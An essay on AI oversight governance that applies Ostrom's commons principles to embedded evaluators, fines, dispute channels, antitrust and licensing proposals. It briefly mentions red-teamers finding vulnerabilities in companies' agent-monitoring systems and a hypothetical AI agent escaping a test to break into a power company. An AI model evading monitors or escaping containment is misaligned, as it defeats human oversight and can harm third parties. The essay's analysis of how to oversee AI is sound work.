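| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, with six staff for four months | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
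| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected safety tests, for six weeks | No results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, and OpenAI can request other redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings |

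Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its evaluators at OpenAI do not have access comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

Restrictions on talking to staff may matter most. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI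 replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they could ask to speak to other employees.

Suppose an engineer notices that her team has switched off a monitor to finish a project on time. She could tell Apollo, but OpenAI would learn of the conversation before Apollo learned the details. If she fears for her job, she may say nothing. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how that limits the findings.

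### What the monitors have found

METR's early work shows that outsiders can find faults that a company has missed. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group, did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities.

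METR has also disagreed with a company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR does not write only to please the companies it reviews.

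Readers cannot fully check METR's judgements in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details might help its rivals move faster. This secrecy protects Anthropic's profits, but it may also protect the public, because a report that explained how to speed up AI research could speed up the race between AI companies.

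METR dealt with the problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence. The farmers of Valencia had an easier task because they could see whether a neighbour had taken water out of turn.

The ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal models is harder to defend. Evaluators moved into the companies largely because some of the worst dangers arise before release, yet Transluce may tell the public only about released models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Reporting to the committee could lead OpenAI to fix a fault, but rivals will not learn from it whether OpenAI has kept its promises.

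### To whom the monitors answer

In the field studies, success was much more common where monitors were users or answered to users. An evaluator inside an AI company could answer to that company, to its rivals or to the public. Current evaluators mostly depend on the company for access and on their own reputations for influence.

An AI developer can end or decline to renew a voluntary oversight arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team, and the two have not yet agreed on the terms of a fuller assessment planned for 2027. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

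AI companies can put pressure on evaluators through access as well as money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing, and METR is funded by donations. But either would lose much of its usefulness if the companies shut it out. Suppose an evaluator believes that a harsh report has a 30 percent chance of ending its access, and that it could otherwise expect to find another ten serious faults. Publishing the report would then mean that, on average, three faults are never found by anyone outside the company. Even an honest evaluator might soften a minor criticism for that reason.

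Gyges also objects that METR is too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An auditor with such ties to a client might have to withdraw.

Ostrom's cases suggest that a monitor's closeness to the people it watches matters less than whether the people it protects have power over it. Guards on the canals of Valencia patrolled among neighbours, but the farmers who employed and watched them would lose water if a guard ignored a theft. People whom an AI company's carelessness would harm have no comparable power over METR. Choosing evaluators with no friends in the industry would not give the public that power, and such evaluators would be hard to find in so small a field.

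METR does have the advantage of working with several companies, much as a village guard watches several farms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Suppose all four promised to monitor every AI agent that can change their code. METR could inspect them and publish only whether each had kept the promise. Each company could then check that its rivals were complying without learning how their systems work, which would make it easier for the companies to restrain themselves on condition that the others do.

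The evaluators have begun to agree on terms among themselves. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The standard covers how to describe access, but does not oblige a company to grant it. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can fine a developer that refuses them access. Those experts answer to a public authority, and the developer cannot dismiss them. But they would normally come in to investigate a particular concern, so they might miss what someone there every day would see.

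### Penalties that rise with the offence

Several laws now follow Ostrom's fifth principle, graduated sanctions, at least on paper.

| Authority | Penalty | How it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Public criticism | With the seriousness of what they can publish |
| California's law of 2025 | Up to $1 million for each violation | With the severity of the violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Up to $1 million at first, then up to $3 million | With repetition |
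| EU AI Act | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | With the nature, gravity and duration of the breach |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Withdrawal of two models | No clear scale |

The EU's penalties for developers of general-purpose models came into force in August 2026. The Commission can start by discussing a problem with the developer, then require it to reduce the risk, and finally restrict or recall the model. These escalating steps are the closest existing match to Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions.

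A fine may still be too small to change what a developer does. Suppose a company with a turnover of €40 billion can gain €2 billion by dropping a safety check. The largest possible fine is €1.2 billion, so the company would still gain €0.8 billion even if it were certain to be fined. Losing the right to sell the model would cost it more. If the model earned €100 million a day, eight days off the market would cancel the remaining gain.

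The small fines in Castellón seem to have worked by showing farmers that the guards were watching. A $1 million fine could work the same way on an AI company that wants to be part of a careful industry, but it would do little to deter one that expects to win the race before anyone can catch it again.

The United States took a much harsher step in June 2026. An executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes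 the result as licensing in practice.

The action showed that a government can stop a leading developer quickly. Starting with withdrawal can also make sense if a single failure could be catastrophic. Japanese villagers who feared a broken dike did not wait for a first offence before acting. But developers can learn from a penalty only if they know what triggers it. When a farmer in Valencia paid a fine, his neighbours knew which rule he had broken. An informal system that grows out of individual decisions gives the next developer much less guidance.

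### Settling disputes

Users also need a quick and cheap way to settle what a rule means. For example, METR has doubts about Anthropic's warning threshold, but Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides whether its models have reached it. METR can publish a different opinion, but it cannot ask an independent court of developers and outsiders to decide.

Under OpenAI's procedure for disputes about access or redactions, Transluce would first go to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take a concern directly to the committee. The committee may be more independent than the executives, but it still belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. In Valencia, by contrast, the syndic of the canal in dispute took no part in the decision.

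AI developers have no agreed judge for disputes between them. Some safety policies let a company relax its safeguards if a rival is careless, so one company's false belief about a rival could lead both to relax theirs. A shared panel could examine the evidence for an accusation of carelessness in confidence and tell the companies only whether the accusation was correct. It would have to decide within days, because a company that expected to wait months would probably act on its own suspicion.

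Governments have begun to address a similar problem between states. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported that the United States and China would hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, China might mistake the break-in for an attack and retaliate. A call within the hour to explain what happened could prevent that.

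The channel meets part of Ostrom's sixth principle because it is quick and cheap. But it only carries messages and provides no ruling on who is right. If China doubted the American explanation, it would still have to choose between trusting the United States and retaliating. Evidence from an evaluator that both governments accepted would make the explanation easier to believe.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

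The seventh principle is that governments should recognise the users' right to make their own rules. AI developers can each adopt strict policies, but competition law limits what they can agree to do together. American courts generally treat an agreement among rivals simply to restrict output as illegal, whether or not it did harm in that case.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that a group could not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition was harmful, and that anyone who wanted an exemption for an industry should ask Congress. A pact among AI companies to release no new models for six months would face the same objection, since its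 supporters would argue that competition makes AI unsafe.

Encouragement from officials would not necessarily protect such a pact. Oil companies that had propped up petrol prices in the 1930s claimed that government officials had known and approved, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, carries less legal risk because companies can use an evaluator without limiting their output.

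The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Agreeing on a common release date is riskier than sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, because it limits how they compete. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. American law generally lets rivals lobby together for a rule that would bind them all. Developers may therefore find it safer to ask Congress to impose a pause than to agree on one themselves, which pushes them towards Hardin's solution of rules enforced by the state.

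European law more readily allows agreements with wider benefits. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed the main makers of washing machines to stop producing and importing the least efficient models. It judged that lower electricity use and pollution outweighed the loss of choice. Developers could make a similar case for agreeing not to sell AI agents that can't be reliably stopped. A general slowdown would be harder to justify, because the benefit is harder to measure and customers would lose much more.

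A government that wanted developers to organise could pass a narrow exemption from competition law. It might cover agreements on testing, monitoring and temporary pauses, require the companies to publish them, and exclude any discussion of prices. Without those limits, a safety pact could become the kind of cartel that Olson described, with large companies using costly rules to keep out small ones.

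### State laws and three proposals in Congress

Ostrom's eighth principle is that small groups should belong to larger ones, so that each problem reaches a level that can handle it. AI oversight already has several levels. A company can stop a misbehaving AI agent within minutes. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU regulates access to a market of about 450 million people, and the US and China now have a channel between them.

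In the United States, the federal level is the weak one. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
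|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and developers would be liable for harm their models unintentionally do to third parties |

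The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problem of monitors whom companies can dismiss. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if it passed in January 2027, they would not begin until the middle of 2028.

Leaving state laws in place has advantages. If California's reporting rule brings in useful warnings, other states and Congress can copy it. If federal officials become too close to the industry, a state can still act. However, a developer may have to deal with several sets of forms and deadlines for the same incident. A common reporting form would remove much of that burden while still letting states ask for more.

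The levels of AI oversight are not properly nested yet. In Murcia, each farmer belonged to a local community whose head represented it at the annual meeting. By contrast, a report to California does not automatically reach the EU or the US–China channel, and companies' evaluators have no regular seat at any of these levels. Officials at one level could therefore know about a serious incident that those at the next have not heard about.

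### Licensing, self-governance or both

Hardin wanted binding rules for everyone, through coercion that a majority had agreed to. Ostrom thought rules often work better if users help make them and larger authorities support them. Both approaches have supporters in AI policy.

The best argument for licensing is that it applies to even the least careful developer before an accident happens. A voluntary pact leaves out anyone who refuses to join, and a fine comes after the harm. A company worth $1 trillion, as in the earlier example, could not pay for a disaster that costs the world $50 trillion, whatever the penalty. Regulators also don't need to know whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because an enforceable licence works in either case.

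The weakness of licensing is that it depends on a regulator who knows enough and uses the power fairly. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and a licensing office could protect large companies by setting tests that small ones cannot afford. Secrecy makes both problems worse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that the government would not explain how its framework worked. Hardin asked for "corrective feedbacks" to keep officials honest, but outsiders cannot correct a decision if they do not know the reasons for it. An American licence would also do little to control a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

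Supporters of industry self-governance can argue that engineers who run a training system know where its monitoring is likely to fail and can change a rule the same day. The engineers may also respect rules they helped to write, as Maine's lobster fishers did. And companies can adopt a common standard in many countries without waiting for a treaty.

But a company can weaken a voluntary rule as quickly as it adopted one. About two months after Altman promised access like an employee's, OpenAI's evaluators announced much narrower terms. OpenAI may widen them, and no law had required it to let the evaluators in. Still, the episode shows that a promise does little to bind a company that can decide what the promise means. Self-governance also gives no vote to the people who bear most of the risk, and competition law prohibits some of the agreements that would matter most.

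A mixed system would let developers help write technical rules while a public authority sets minimum standards and enforces them. The EU already has something like this. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they comply.

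This approach fits the field evidence best, since many of Ostrom's successful systems combined users' rules with public courts or laws. It could also fix the main fault in present monitoring without a full licensing system. METR and similar groups could keep their skilled staff and their place inside the companies, but the law would fund them through a levy and bar developers from removing them without a regulator's consent.

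The danger is that everyone involved relies on someone else. Suppose a company's own reviewers and an outside evaluator each catch 80 percent of serious faults, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they miss only 4 percent. If each becomes less careful because the other is there, and catches only 50 percent, together they miss 25 percent, which is more than the 20 percent one careful reviewer would miss alone. The regulator can reduce this risk by occasionally planting known faults and publishing how many each side finds.

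Even a good mixture works only within the jurisdiction of the authority that backs it. The farmers near Valencia and the water producers near Los Angeles could take a dispute to a court that everyone on the canal or above the aquifer had to obey. The United States and China have no such court, so any limit they agree on will last only as long as each can see that the other is keeping it and both still prefer it to a race.
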